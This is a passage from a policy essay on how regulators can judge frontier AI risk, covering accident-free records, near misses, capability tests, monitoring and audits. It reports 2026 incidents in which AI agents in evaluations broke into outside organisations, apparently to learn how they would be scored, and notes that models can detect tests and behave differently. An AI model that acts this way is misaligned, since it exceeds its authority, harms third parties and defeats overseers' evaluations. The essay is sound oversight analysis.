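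The developers may also disagree with the public about how much risk the body should accept. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) criticises an October 2026 interview in which Altman called for a "lighter touch regulatory stance" and said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Shared fate gives companies much more reason to prevent disasters that would ruin the industry than harms that it would survive.

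## What a record without accidents shows

People who want lighter rules for AI can point out that no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. Each year without one may look like another reason to trust the developers. We can use simple arithmetic to estimate roughly how much evidence such a year provides.

### What ten quiet years can rule out

Suppose a developer has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe every year, and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* such years in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used the same formula for computer programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, with *n* as the number of inputs a program receives.

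The formula can also be used to find the values of *p* that an accident-free record makes implausible. By convention, statisticians rule out a value with 95 per cent confidence if it would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>. Since e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, *np* is about 3, so the upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*.

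If a developer goes ten years without causing a catastrophe, that rules out an annual risk above 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but not a risk of 10 per cent. Ruling out an annual risk above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, which a dozen developers could accumulate between them in 250 years.

The combined record of several developers also gives evidence only about their average risk. Ten developers with ten accident-free years each have 100 accident-free years in total, which limits their average risk to about 3 per cent a year. But if nine of them were perfectly safe and the tenth had a yearly risk of 26 per cent, that record would be about as likely as if all ten had a yearly risk of 3 per cent.

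Counting conversations instead of years does not lower the limit on the yearly risk. A developer might prefer to count conversations, because people hold huge numbers of them with its models and any of them could go wrong. Suppose there are a billion conversations a year. Ten years without an accident then contain ten billion trials, and the limit on the risk per conversation is about 3 in ten billion. People will hold another billion conversations next year, so the limit on the yearly risk is still 26 per cent.

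### Telling a careful developer from a careless one

A regulator may care less about the exact risk than about which developers to trust. Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while the other half are careless and have a 1 per cent chance. Of 1,000 careful developers, about 990 would get through ten years without a catastrophe, as would about 904 of 1,000 careless ones. The probability that a developer with a clean record is careful is therefore 990/1,894, or about 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before the record is considered.

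| Quiet years at one developer | Yearly risks they rule out | Probability that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% | 50.2% |
| 10 | Above 26% | 52% |
| 100 | Above 3% | 71% |
| 300 | Above 1% | 94% |

A single catastrophe would be much more informative. Careless developers cause ten times as many catastrophes as careful ones, so the probability that the developer was careful would fall from 50 to 9 per cent. But safety rules are meant to prevent the catastrophe that would provide this evidence.

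The result depends on how reckless the careless developers are. If their yearly risk were 10 per cent, ten quiet years would raise the probability that a developer was careful from 50 to 74 per cent. A quiet decade is therefore some evidence against extreme recklessness, but it hardly helps distinguish a 1 per cent yearly risk from a 0.1 per cent one. That difference matters a great deal when the harm could be mass casualties.

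### When the record belongs to an older model

Engineers met this problem decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a program that has run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing. They calculated that, for an observer with no other information, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). After ten years without failure, the chance of ten more is one half. Someone with good independent reasons to trust the program can be more optimistic, but mostly because of those reasons rather than the failure-free record.

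Aviation rules often require less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test a system that averages ten billion hours between failures to see it fail once. The expected wait is more than a million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A developer with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 has an hourly risk of about 1 in 9 million, which is close to the 1 in 10 million below which Butler and Finelli use the term "ultrareliability".

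Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry about whether the simulation was accurate. Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that they had never claimed a fixed numerical limit on what engineers could establish, since this depends on the system and on what other evidence engineers can collect.

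All these calculations assume the system stays the same, but AI models change. Even repairing a program can add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make it. They think engineers can count experience with earlier products as evidence about a new one only if the products are very similar, and they say nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

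Frontier developers replace their models often and want each one to do things the previous one couldn't. If only the current model's record counts, one year of use without an accident rules out only yearly risks above 95 per cent. Earlier years still provide some evidence, because a developer keeps many of its staff, methods and safeguards. But a model that knew too little biology to help anyone make a weapon would have had a clean record even without safeguards, so its record is very weak evidence about a successor that knows enough.

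Trusting the developer's methods instead of a particular model doesn't solve the problem either. If a method has produced a product that met its safety requirement in every one of *n* attempts, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will do so next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), for an observer with no other information. A developer with eight such successes would have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding with the ninth model. But eight models that haven't caused a catastrophe may include some that were dangerous but happened not to cause one, so even 90 per cent may be too high.

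### Catastrophes with no survivors

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so people will never find human extinction in their past, whether the risk was high or low. According to this selection argument, humanity's survival so far is not evidence about how likely AI was to destroy it.

Philosophers disagree about this selection argument. One reply is that survival was more likely if the risk was low, so being alive is some evidence that it was. A prisoner who survives a firing squad couldn't have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the soldiers missed on purpose. Defenders can answer that the prisoner knew he was facing a firing squad before the shots, whereas nobody can exchange information with the people in histories that ended.

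Over a period as short as ten years, the selection argument and the reply to it give similar results. If every catastrophe in the earlier example killed everyone, the probability that the developer was careful would stay at 50 per cent under the selection argument and rise to 52 under the reply. The selection argument doesn't apply to an attack that killed a million people, since the survivors would know about it.

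### How organisations read a quiet record

Organisations often take more reassurance from an accident-free record than the statistics justify. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process behind this. People break a safety norm repeatedly without disaster, and eventually they stop seeing it as a breach. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies her account to AI companies.

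For years before the launch, engineers had documented erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each flight that returned safely seemed to confirm that the damage was acceptable. NASA was also behind schedule, and the burden of proof gradually shifted to people who wanted to delay a flight. On the night before the launch, engineers from Morton Thiokol, NASA's contractor, warned that the seals might fail in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. NASA launched anyway, and *Challenger* broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts. By the earlier formula, the shuttle programme's 24 previous flights without a disaster had ruled out only risks above about 12 per cent per flight.

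NASA had more evidence than those 24 safe landings, because the damaged seals were near misses, events that could have led to disaster but didn't. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure. They seem to have judged the manager by the outcome, even when luck had decided it.

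A second set of studies examined people's own choices. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed participants data on past failures and gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. Across these studies, people with information about near misses chose the riskier option more readily because the situation felt safer to them, not necessarily because they thought failure was less likely. Teaching managers to calculate the odds may therefore not be enough, since they can know the odds and still feel safe.

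Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that a near miss can prompt people to act, but that people underestimate later dangers when they interpret it as a disaster that didn't occur. Managers can also influence how people respond. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, NASA recorded near misses better and made more use of them when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of its projects.

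### Whether AI companies are drifting

Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are exposed to the same process. Besides *Challenger* and Three Mile Island, they discuss the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had gradually given a piece of flight software more control over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In all three cases, they find pressure to keep to a schedule or beat a competitor, reassurance from past success, warnings that didn't reach the right people, and regulators who had grown too close to the industry.

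Barkett and colleagues argue that each AI model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. Companies can also relax many of their own safety rules without breaking any law. The record already contains warnings, and Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems.

Barkett and colleagues picked three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. To estimate that, a researcher would also need to study organisations that relaxed their standards and never had an accident, and ones that kept their standards for decades. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The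 review suggests that drift is common, but it doesn't measure how often drift leads to disaster.

AI companies also differ from NASA and Boeing. Engineers can measure the erosion of a seal, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in an AI model is a warning or normal. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers are much more aware of the dangers than the older organisations were at a similar stage. They add that awareness may not help if the pressures inside the company stay the same, but admit that this is hard to verify.

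Safety researchers have resigned and AI companies have rewritten their safety frameworks, which could mean that standards are slipping or that companies are learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest examining the order of events. Companies that are learning would change their rules after new safety findings, while companies whose standards are slipping would loosen them after moves by competitors. Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped a safety guarantee, which fits slipping standards. But one decision at one company doesn't establish a trend, and nobody has yet done the full comparison.

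Barkett and colleagues want companies to treat past releases as "precedent rather than proof" and to produce new safety evidence for each generation of models. This is good advice even if companies' standards haven't slipped, because the software research reaches much the same conclusion without assuming that they have.

### Reading danger into the same silence

An accident would make it more likely that a developer was careless, so the absence of an accident must make carelessness slightly less likely. A long period without accidents is therefore not a sign that a disaster is becoming more likely. Drift in safety practices could raise the risk while the record stays clean, but a critic who thinks this is happening needs other evidence, such as a series of weakened safety frameworks.

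A record without catastrophes doesn't refute most pessimistic estimates of risk. A developer with a 10 per cent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe would still have a 35 per cent chance of going ten years without one, so such a decade is only weak evidence against that estimate. It would be strong evidence against an estimate of 50 per cent, because the chance of that record would then be about 1 in 1,000.

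The record barely changes less extreme views. In the example of careful and careless developers, a supporter who starts out 90 per cent sure that a developer is careful will be about 91 per cent sure after ten years without an accident. A critic who starts out 10 per cent sure will be about 11 per cent sure. They will disagree almost as much as they did at the beginning.

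## Whether near misses and tests can replace the missing outcomes

Even if catastrophes are too rare to track directly, a regulator could watch something more frequent, if it rises and falls with the chance of a catastrophe. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer think performance-based rules can work when a government can cheaply measure either the results or "well-correlated proxies" for them. A good proxy would move frontier AI from the bottom row of their table to the top, so the government could set a limit on the proxy and let developers choose how to meet it. Customers and investors could also tell careful developers from careless ones, which would make the main argument against self-regulation much weaker.

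### What makes a proxy good

No scientific law fixes how a model's test score relates to the chance of mass casualties. By contrast, the fuel a power station burns is an excellent proxy for its carbon dioxide emissions, because chemistry fixes how much each tonne of coal produces.

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats a safety framework as a measurement model, which uses observable evidence to estimate something that cannot be observed. A court does this when it uses a defendant's criminal history to estimate the chance that he will reoffend. The paper analyses the first version of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since rewritten. That version used test results and other evidence to place each AI model at one of several safety levels, and the level served as a proxy for the unobservable risk.

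Social scientists judge measures of this kind by their validity and reliability. A valid measure tracks what it is supposed to track, and a reliable one gives the same result no matter who applies it. Reliability is of little use without validity, because ten laboratories could agree exactly on a model's score in a biology exam unrelated to weapons.

A proxy that a regulator depends on must also vary often enough to reveal differences between companies within a few years, and the people who have to act must be able to see it. It should also be hard to improve without reducing the risk, or companies will put their effort into the proxy, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts.

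### How much near misses could add

Near misses seem promising because they happen more often than catastrophes. In the earlier example, a careless developer had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one had a 0.1 per cent chance. If both have about 100 near misses for every catastrophe, the careless developer will average one near miss a year and the careful one will average one every ten years.

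The chance that the careless developer gets through three years without a near miss is e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5 per cent. For the careful developer it is e<sup>−0.3</sup>, or about 74 per cent. Three years without a near miss are therefore about 15 times as likely if the developer is careful, and an observer who began 50 per cent sure that it was careful would become 94 per cent sure. An observer who could count only catastrophes needed 300 years without one to become that sure.

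The gain depends on outsiders learning about the near misses. The table shows how strongly three years without a reported near miss suggest that a developer is careful, if the careful developer reports every near miss and the careless one reports only some.

| Share of near misses that the careless developer reports | Odds in favour of the developer being careful | Probability that it is careful |
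|---|---|---|
| All | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| Half | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| A tenth | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| None | 0.74 to 1 | 43% |

If the careless developer reports a tenth of its near misses, it produces one report every ten years, the same as the careful developer, and an observer cannot tell them apart by their reports. If it reports none, having no reports becomes a slightly bad sign, because a careful and honest developer sometimes has a near miss to report. A regulator that ranked companies with fewer reports as safer would then favor the careless developer.

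The figure of 100 near misses per catastrophe is also an assumption, and it has to hold for both developers. A company might eliminate the kind of near miss that everyone counts without fixing the causes of a catastrophe.

### How the nuclear regulator uses near misses

American nuclear regulation has one of the most developed systems for learning from near misses. In 1978, a committee reviewing the government's main study of reactor risk recommended analysing smaller events that could have led to a severe accident. In the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to do this, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

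The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Companies that run reactors have to report certain failures to the NRC. Staff at a national laboratory read the 100 to 200 reports that arrive in a typical year and screen out about 85 per cent of them. Analysts assess the rest using a computer model of the plant, which represents the combinations of failures that could damage its reactor core.

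The analysts then calculate how close the plant came to core damage. If the reactor shut down unexpectedly, they estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed as well. If equipment was broken but the reactor kept running, they estimate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. They generally call an event a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

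Analysts would miss some precursors without this work. In one of the NRC's examples, an emergency diesel generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it could not have worked at any time since the previous test. During that month, maintenance staff also had the plant's other generator out of service for five days. If the plant had lost outside power on one of those days, neither generator would have been available. The analysts look for such overlaps by reading a plant's other reports from the same period.

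The highest chance of core damage on the NRC's list is 40 per cent, for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. An engineer started the fire while using a candle to check for air leaks, and it cut power to safety systems. The NRC puts the chance at one in a thousand for a less dramatic event at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted.

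The NRC's figures also allow a rough check of whether near misses predict accidents. Adding up the probabilities for every significant precursor from 1969 to January 1979 gives about 0.95 expected cases of core damage. One occurred, at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Significant precursors since then add up to about 0.11, and no American commercial reactor has had core damage in that time. The match is encouraging, but Browns Ferry and one other event account for 0.7 of the 0.95, and the analysts made their estimates after Three Mile Island. The NRC also thinks its older, simpler calculations may have overstated some risks.

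Significant precursors have become rare. The NRC lists more than 50 from before 1991 and only four since, the last being the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors of all sizes between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of the 74 account for about 65 per cent of the combined risk, so a simple count is a poor measure of risk. One of the ten precursors in 2024 came from an inspection finding about a fault for which the company had filed no event report.

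Even with this much information, the NRC treats precursor data as only one input to its judgement of reactor safety. It uses the programme mainly to measure risk across all the country's reactors, because a single plant has too few precursors to judge it by. The South Texas plant, for instance, had only one before 2024 and then three in one year. This supports the National Academies committee's doubts about using near misses as enforceable limits.

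AI has no equivalent of the plant model. Engineers can build one for reactors because they know how a core overheats and have decades of data on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, nobody can calculate whether the chance of a catastrophe was one in a hundred or one in ten million. It is possible to count AI near misses, but estimating how close each one came to catastrophe, which the nuclear programme relied on most, is mostly guesswork.

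### Low injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a processing unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which probably caught fire when a nearby truck's engine backfired.

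The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board investigated the disaster and concluded in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) that the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries was a "misleading indicator" of how well BP was preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. The rate counted recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers each year, and BP's version gave a death the same weight as any other injury. Managers had based safety campaigns, goals and rewards on this rate.

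An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker reached the same conclusion. In a statement reported by CBS News, the panel credited BP with significantly improving its personal injury rate before the disaster, but found that the company had mistaken this improvement for evidence about the larger hazard. The injury rate was a bad proxy for explosion risk because injuries and explosions require different precautions. Handrails and protective clothing prevent many injuries but do nothing to stop a tower from overflowing.

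The injury rate misled the government as well. OSHA, the worker-safety agency, focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which drew attention away from rare disasters. It had inspected Texas City several times, mainly after deaths, without recognising that a catastrophe was likely. After the explosion it found 301 wilful violations.

The refinery had much better evidence in near misses involving the same equipment as the disaster. In earlier years, the stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the tower had reached high liquid levels during most start-ups. Neither BP nor Amoco, which owned the refinery until 1999, investigated these events. The CSB also found that managers didn't encourage staff to report safety problems and that some staff feared retaliation if they did.

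One of the tower's instruments failed in a similar way, giving a plausible reading for a liquid level it could not measure. At 1.04 p.m., sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control system showed 7.9 feet.

The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* records the agency's advice that BP's senior executives use both leading and lagging indicators of process safety. Lagging indicators count failures such as leaks, while leading indicators track the condition of safeguards, for example by counting overdue repairs. Leading indicators are attractive for AI because they can be measured without anything going wrong, but someone still has to show that the safeguards they track prevent catastrophes.

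### Tests of dangerous capabilities

The capability tests in safety frameworks predict what a model could do for a user about as skilled and persistent as the testers. Success on a test shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may succeed later with better tools or a more ingenious user.

Kasirzadeh makes a similar point about red-teaming, in which testers play the part of people trying to misuse a model. Its success depends on the testers' expertise and creativity, which real attackers may exceed. People also use released models in ways that the tests didn't cover, which may expose failures that the testers never saw. Developers usually test models one at a time, but several models that each fall below a threshold might exceed it together. Models can also detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

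A capability is also only one part of a risk. Suppose ten groups try to build a biological weapon each year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success. The yearly chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 per cent. If a model raised each group's chance to 0.5 per cent, the yearly risk would be about 5 per cent. A very good test might measure the increase in each group's chance, but it couldn't measure how many groups were trying.

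Researchers have made little progress in checking these tests against what people do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with either an AI model or ordinary internet access. About 5 per cent of those with a model completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Models of that period already did well on written biology tests, so those tests seem to have overstated the practical danger. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and it used models that are now more than a year old. It provides little evidence of what a current model could do, or how much it might help a trained biologist.

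### Forecasts of rare behaviour

Other proxies estimate how often a model will do something harmful. Testers can ask far fewer questions than the public will. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 10,000 test questions, the rule for quiet records excludes only rates above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the model could still give 300,000 dangerous answers over a billion questions.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow this gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the probability, however small, that each test question would produce a dangerous answer, rather than waiting for one to appear. They found that the highest probability in a set of questions rises predictably as the set grows, so they could extrapolate to larger sets.

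Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1 million chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10 million questions will have a 1 in 100 chance, even though the testers never saw a dangerous answer.

The researchers forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, then compared the forecasts with results from larger sets of questions. The method worked for sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the original. This is a stronger check than most AI proxies have had, because the forecasts could have turned out wrong. But going from 10,000 questions to a billion is a 100,000-fold increase, well beyond the tested range.

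The method also needs someone to name the behaviour in advance and choose questions like those people will ask. Attackers keep rewording a request until it works, so their questions aren't typical. An unprecedented catastrophe might come from a behaviour nobody thought to name. The forecasts are best suited to known faults in ordinary use, where they can show a developer that a clean test is less reassuring than it looks.

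### Monitoring models in use

Developers can avoid some of these problems by monitoring what people and AI agents do with a released model. They then don't have to guess what users will ask. The main difficulty is that dangerous cases are very rare.

Suppose people have a billion conversations a year with a model, and 100 of them involve serious work on a weapon. An automatic monitor catches 90 of these but also flags one in every thousand harmless conversations. It will flag about a million conversations, so reviewers will have to look at roughly 11,000 harmless ones for each dangerous one. The developer can add filters to shorten the list, but each filter may discard some of the 90.

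A developer can measure its false alarms by reading the conversations that its monitor flags. It can't count the dangerous conversations that the monitor missed, because they were never flagged for review. The best remedy is to copy Braithwaite's quality manager, who slipped understrength product into his laboratory's samples. A developer can plant conversations that imitate an attack and count how many its staff notice. This tests the monitor only on attacks that the developer can imagine.

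Monitoring detects misuse as it happens, so it is closer to the outcome than testing is, but it helps only if someone reads the alert in time. The incidents of 2026 gave outsiders their first substantial evidence of how quickly developers notice problems.

### Who noticed the agent incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, four days later, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which it published in August.

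The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, which a developer has every reason to watch. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. This activity left plenty of traces, but nobody at OpenAI recognised it in time to stop the attack.

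Another case, a June intrusion at an Australian agency, took much longer to surface. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government in September. The Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations that went back to April. Detection was quicker in September, when OpenAI noticed on the 20th that an agent in a training run had made unauthorised contact with an outside system. It stopped the run and had reported the event by 25 September. The quicker detection may reflect better monitoring after July, or this case may have been easier to spot.

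If incidents take about three months to reach the government, the regulator's record of the most recent three months will always be empty. An official who reviewed OpenAI's record at the end of July would have found nothing about the Australian intrusion. OpenAI didn't know about it either, so a law that punished late reporting would have made no difference until August.

Before these incidents, few people were trying to collect this kind of information. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) found in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harm but didn't track near misses. They proposed that developers report safety incidents, including harms that didn't materialise, to governments, other developers and independent experts. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, and only the government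 would receive commercially sensitive details.

This exchange gives developers a reason to join, since they would learn from one another's mistakes. It gives them less reason to report thoroughly, because a company could report a tenth of its near misses and still read everyone else's. Careful and careless developers would then look alike, as they do in one row of the earlier table. The NRC reduces this problem by sending its own inspectors into plants. In AI, the closest equivalent to these inspectors has been victims such as Hugging Face, but victims can reveal only incidents that reach outside the company and are noticed there. If an agent deceives its own developer's staff, or a user gets halfway to a weapon and gives up, there is no outside victim to report it.

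### Whether the record is still clean

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, but frontier AI no longer has an accident-free record. Between April and July 2026, AI agents intruded on at least five organisations that had nothing to do with running them. These were more than failed tests, because the organisations were real. The agents' developers took the intrusions seriously enough to pause some of their work.

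People can reasonably disagree about how close these events came to something worse. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them, which is quite different from trying to cause mass harm. But agents with the same skills could do far more damage if they had another goal.

The incidents also concern only one route to catastrophe, AI agents acting outside their authority. They provide almost no evidence about whether a model has helped anyone work towards a biological weapon, because a failed attempt would probably leave no public trace. Observers still have little evidence about that danger except that no disaster has happened.

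Near misses are also a poor basis for ranking developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed intrusions by their agents during evaluations. A developer that has disclosed none may have controlled its agents better, run fewer such evaluations, or looked less carefully at what happened in them.

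## Whether outsiders can judge a risk process that no outcome has tested

An inspector with enough access can find out whether a company followed its own plan for managing risk. It is harder to find out whether the plan made anyone safer, because that requires comparing what happened under the plan with what happened without it. Frontier AI has no catastrophes to compare, so an inspector would have to recognise a good risk process before any disaster had tested it. American regulators have required risk planning in other industries since the 1990s, and their experience gives some idea of how well inspectors can do this.

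### Planning rules for meat, chemicals and toxic substances

The US Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversees. *Management-Based Regulation* reports that these inspectors could check whether staff followed a plant's safety plan but not whether the plan was any good, because judging that takes expert knowledge of how bacteria get into meat. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review every plan. In 2000 and 2001, the department examined 47 plants in depth, just under 1 per cent of those it inspects. It found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42.

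The department tested meat for *Salmonella* before and after the rule took effect, and contamination fell by about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product. Anyone who saw only the reviews would have concluded that the rule was failing. An incomplete plan may still make a plant cleaner, or the missing hazards may have been ones that seldom make people ill. The department also set limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli* alongside the planning rule, so some plants may have cleaned up to pass the bacteria tests, whatever their plans contained.

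The evidence on chemical accidents is weaker. Damage claims in the American chemical industry fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997, but the worker-safety agency adopted its planning rule only in 1992, about halfway through the period, and the Environmental Protection Agency followed in 1996. The industry's own Responsible Care programme also began within the period. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) puts it in the same category as the federal accident rule because both try to change how managers run a plant. An industry-wide total can't separate the effects of the two, and one large explosion just inside or outside the period could change it a great deal. In 2018, the National Academies' *Summary Assessment* still found a lack of systematic research on how well different types of safety rule work.

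Massachusetts credits its planning law with at least part of a 41 per cent fall in firms' use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999. Toxic emissions in the state fell by 87 per cent, more than the national average. But many other New England states also beat that average, including some without a comparable law. Something else in the region, such as the decline of old factories, may have caused much of the improvement.

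A better test compares many plants under planning laws with similar plants elsewhere. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, did this for state pollution programmes and found that plants under planning laws cut their toxic releases more than other plants. This is the group's best evidence that requiring a plan can change results even when the law sets no target. Its weakness is that plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant under scrutiny might pollute less, or it might count its pollution more honestly.

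These results weakly support planning rules. They depended on numbers from outside the plans, such as bacteria counts, damage claims and pounds of toxic chemicals. Without those numbers, researchers couldn't have noticed that meat became safer while inspectors were failing most of the plans they reviewed, or that many other New England states also beat the national average on toxic emissions.

### What an AI auditor could check against results

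Suppose that 20 of every 100 samples from a poultry plant contain *Salmonella*, and that a new safety plan is meant to halve that rate. After the plan takes effect, an inspector takes another 100 samples. If the plan did nothing, the chance of finding ten or fewer contaminated samples is about 0.6 per cent, so a result that low is good evidence that the plan worked. The test might take a few weeks.

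Suppose a safety standard would cut an AI developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. To see the same drop from 20 events to 10, researchers would need 2,000 developer-years without the standard and 2,000 with it. A dozen developers would take more than 300 years to provide this, and would cause about 30 catastrophes in that time. Bennear's method doesn't help either, because it needs thousands of plants and there are only a few frontier developers.

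Outsiders can still test parts of a developer's process. Suppose a plan requires an automatic monitor to flag conversations about building weapons, trained staff to review each alert within an hour, and the company to add safeguards to any model that helps novices complete more than 20 per cent of a set of laboratory tasks. An auditor can read the logs to see whether staff met the one-hour limit, and can test the monitor with imitation attacks.

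The 20 per cent threshold cannot be tested like a meat plant's minimum cooking temperature, which microbiologists can check by heating infected meat to that temperature and counting the surviving bacteria. No experiment can show that 20 per cent is a safer threshold than 40, or that 5 would be needlessly strict, because nobody knows how often novices with that much help would go on to attack people. The auditor can ask how the company chose the number and whether its reasons make sense. But two competent auditors could disagree about those reasons, and later events would probably not show which was right.

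Outsiders can therefore show that a process is bad much more easily than they can show that it is good enough. If the monitor misses 40 of 100 planted attacks, the company has a problem whatever the true risk of catastrophe. If the monitor catches all 100, the auditor has learned only that it works against attacks the auditor could imagine. Similarly, the reviewers of the 47 meat plants could recognise a hazard missing from a plant's analysis without waiting for anyone to fall ill, but they couldn't say how many illnesses a complete analysis would prevent.

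Outside inspection is useful for setting a minimum standard, which companies would fail if they never tested for a known danger or ignored their own alerts. Inspection is much less useful for deciding whether a developer that passes should release a model that might be extremely dangerous.

### Auditors under state, European and voluntary rules

Several outside judges of frontier developers had begun work or were due to start by December 2026. They differ in how much they can see and who appoints them.

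| Outside judge | What it may inspect | Standard | Who chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor under Illinois law, from 2028** | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The state law and accepted auditing practice | The developer |
| **Outside assessors under California and New York law** | Whatever the developer allows | Whatever the developer agrees with them | The developer, if it uses any |
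| **European Commission, since August 2026** | Documents and the model itself | The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | The Commission |
| **Auditor under the White House accord** | The company's controls, monitoring and detection | Whether these work as the company intended | The developer |
| **METR staff at Anthropic, since October 2026** | Most of what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | METR's own judgement | Anthropic chooses; evaluators aren't supposed to depend on it financially |

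Illinois is the only American state that requires an independent audit of frontier AI developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates wanted one in the California and New York laws too, but legislators dropped the idea in both. Those two states require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* treats this as a policy that developers write for themselves. A developer could presumably comply by describing a very limited role for outsiders.

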